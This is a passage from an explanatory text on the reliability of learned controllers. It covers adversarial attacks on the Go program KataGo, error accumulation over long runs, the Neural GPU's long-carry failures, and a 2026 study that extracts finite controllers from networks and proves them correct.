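| Added positions, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | ring, tenth attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |

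In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Training this adversary took 6 per cent of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat. The adversary in the last row took less than 5 per cent.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary against KataGo and KataGo against the adversary. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the latest adversary, and it also beat the earlier ones. But the next adversary won again by making small changes to the shape of the ring, which make little difference to a human defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that too, so the convolutional design is not the cause of the weakness.

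The defences helped somewhat. Attacks on the retrained networks became less reliable when KataGo examined more positions, and beating the nine-round version when it searched heavily took more computation than before. But success against every known attack was a poor predictor of success against the next one. The same applies to a controller retrained on every failure found so far, so it needs a new search, preferably by a method that did not supply the training cases.

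Unlike a Go opponent trying to win, wind and friction do not target a controller's weaknesses. If a controller faces only natural disturbances, a failure that requires a precisely planned sequence of inputs may be too rare to matter. Such a failure matters much more if people can influence the inputs and gain from it.

### Long runs

Even a tiny error rate becomes important over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability 99.99 per cent, independently of the others, the probability that 10,000 steps all succeed is

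$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

For a 99 per cent chance of completing the run, the error rate per step would have to be about one in a million.

Errors in a closed loop are rarely independent. A thermostat can correct for one bad reading a minute later, but one lost carry makes a long addition wrong. A controller may also make no errors on short runs and fail on every run beyond a certain length.

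Random tests can miss a network's failures, as they did with the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015. It learned binary addition from numbers of up to 20 digits and then added random 2,000-digit numbers correctly. A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found that it failed on sums with long carries and on some highly regular inputs.

Adding random binary numbers almost never produces a long carry. A carry starts where both digits are 1, with probability 1/4, and passes through each further position with probability 1/2. Fewer than one in a billion random 2,000-digit sums contain a carry that passes through 40 positions. The sum $111\ldots1 + 1$ carries through every position, but random tests are unlikely to include it.

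### Fifty million correct steps

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, study controllers for which one can test much longer runs and, in the end, prove the result. The plant is an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. A small network makes these choices. For each symbol $x$ it has a matrix $A[x]$ that updates its memory,

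$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1},$$

and two more matrices that score the possible symbols and moves. The network takes the option with the highest score.

A hand-written expert program supplies the training data. Each training trace lists what the expert read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state, so the network has to learn what to remember.

| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers passed in tests |
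|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The last column gives the longest lengths tested, not the lengths at which the networks failed. With the Neural GPU in mind, Papazov and colleagues tested ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes 50,070,010 steps, because the controller must move back and forth across the digits. The network matched the expert at every step. These results come from the best networks. Success depended on how the learning rate changed during training, and more training did not always help.

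The same method produced a network that runs other programs. It learned from 75 traces of five programs, on inputs of at most five symbols. Without further training, it ran those five programs and five new ones correctly on inputs of up to 500 symbols. The longest run took 15.3 million steps.

If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error, a run of 50 million correct steps would have a probability of about $e^{-50}$, so this network's rate of random errors must be far lower. But most steps in the run repeat a few situations, so the run does not rule out a consistent error on some other input.

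### Wrong controllers that pass every short test

Papazov and colleagues built two controllers that are wrong in this way. One adds binary numbers and has 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. The other multiplies them and has 38 states, compared with the expert's 32. Both match the expert at every step for all numbers up to the training length, but stop too early on longer ones. The wrong adder would therefore fit a training set of every possible short sum as well as the expert does.

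Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent these wrong controllers, yet most of them learned rules that kept working. In each of the larger sets of runs for binary addition and multiplication, five of six configurations passed the tests at full length. Gradient descent therefore seems more likely to find rules that generalise, at least for these networks and starting weights. Papazov and colleagues leave open why this happens and how reliably.

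Testing on longer inputs cannot, in general, establish that two controllers always behave identically. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of controllers of this kind, a length $L$ such that identical behavior on all inputs up to length $L$ guarantees identical behavior on all inputs. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Roughly, for any program, one can build two controllers that run it for one step per input symbol and behave differently only if it has halted by the end of the input.

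This depends on the grid being unlimited. For two finite machines that only read their input from start to finish, a sufficient length exists and is smaller than their combined number of states. But a controller that can write on the unlimited grid and later read what it wrote has unlimited memory, even if the controller itself is tiny.

### Extracting a controller and proving it correct

The lemma rules out a general test length, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular controller. Such a proof is difficult because even a small network can have an enormous number of different memory vectors $h$. Papazov and colleagues therefore first extract a small finite controller from the network, in one of two ways.

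The first method groups similar memory vectors:

1. Run the network on random inputs and record every memory vector.
2. Link vectors that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and treat each linked group as one state.
3. Record which state follows which for each symbol, and merge states until every symbol leads from each state to only one next state.
4. If the merged states would have to behave inconsistently, halve $\varepsilon$ and start again.

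The second method applies to a version of the network whose matrices contain probabilities. Further training with a penalty pushes each set of probabilities towards a single 1 with zeros elsewhere. The extracted controller then always takes the most likely option.

The result is a table of states and transitions, small enough for a proof by hand. The proof matches each extracted state, together with the contents of the grid, to a stage of the expert's procedure, then shows that every step takes the same action as the expert and preserves the match. By induction, the table and the expert behave identically for any number of steps and stop at the same step.

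Eight such proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication and the network that runs other programs. The arithmetic proofs hold for numbers of any length, and the controllers extracted for the last task correctly run every program for a Turing machine with a binary alphabet. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. Programs also check the finite list of transitions in each proof.

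### From the extracted controller back to the network

These proofs concern the extracted controllers. Carrying them back to the networks takes a further assumption, which differs between the two methods.

The first method depends on the assumption that no further run of the network will change the extracted table. In one experiment the table stopped changing after 23 runs. That is good evidence for the assumption, but it still comes from a finite number of tests, while the assumption covers all inputs.

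For the second method, the assumption is that the memory vector always stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the vector that represents the correct state exactly. Let $\mu$ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when the memory is exact, and let $\rho$ now be the largest rounding error in a score. The network then always chooses the same action as the extracted controller if

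$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

The rounding error counts twice because it can lower the correct action's score and raise a competitor's. For example, if $\mu = 0.9$ and rounding is negligible, the memory vector can be off by 0.8 without causing an error.

The difficult part is the word "always", because small errors can build up. During training with the penalty, the second-largest probabilities fell to about $10^{-7}$. Suppose that this much weight leaks away from the correct state at every step and never returns. After 50 million steps, the correct state would keep only

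$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{50{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-5} \approx 0.7\%$$

of the weight. With longer training and a stronger penalty, the leak shrank to the smallest positive number that the computer's arithmetic can represent. That makes a harmful build-up very unlikely over any practical run, but the number is still not zero, and Papazov and colleagues support the assumption with measurements instead of a proof.

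An engineer can avoid both assumptions by running the extracted controller instead of the network, because the proof then applies directly to the controller in use. The proof also doesn't have to allow for errors in the plant model, because the grid, unlike any physical plant, follows its rules exactly.
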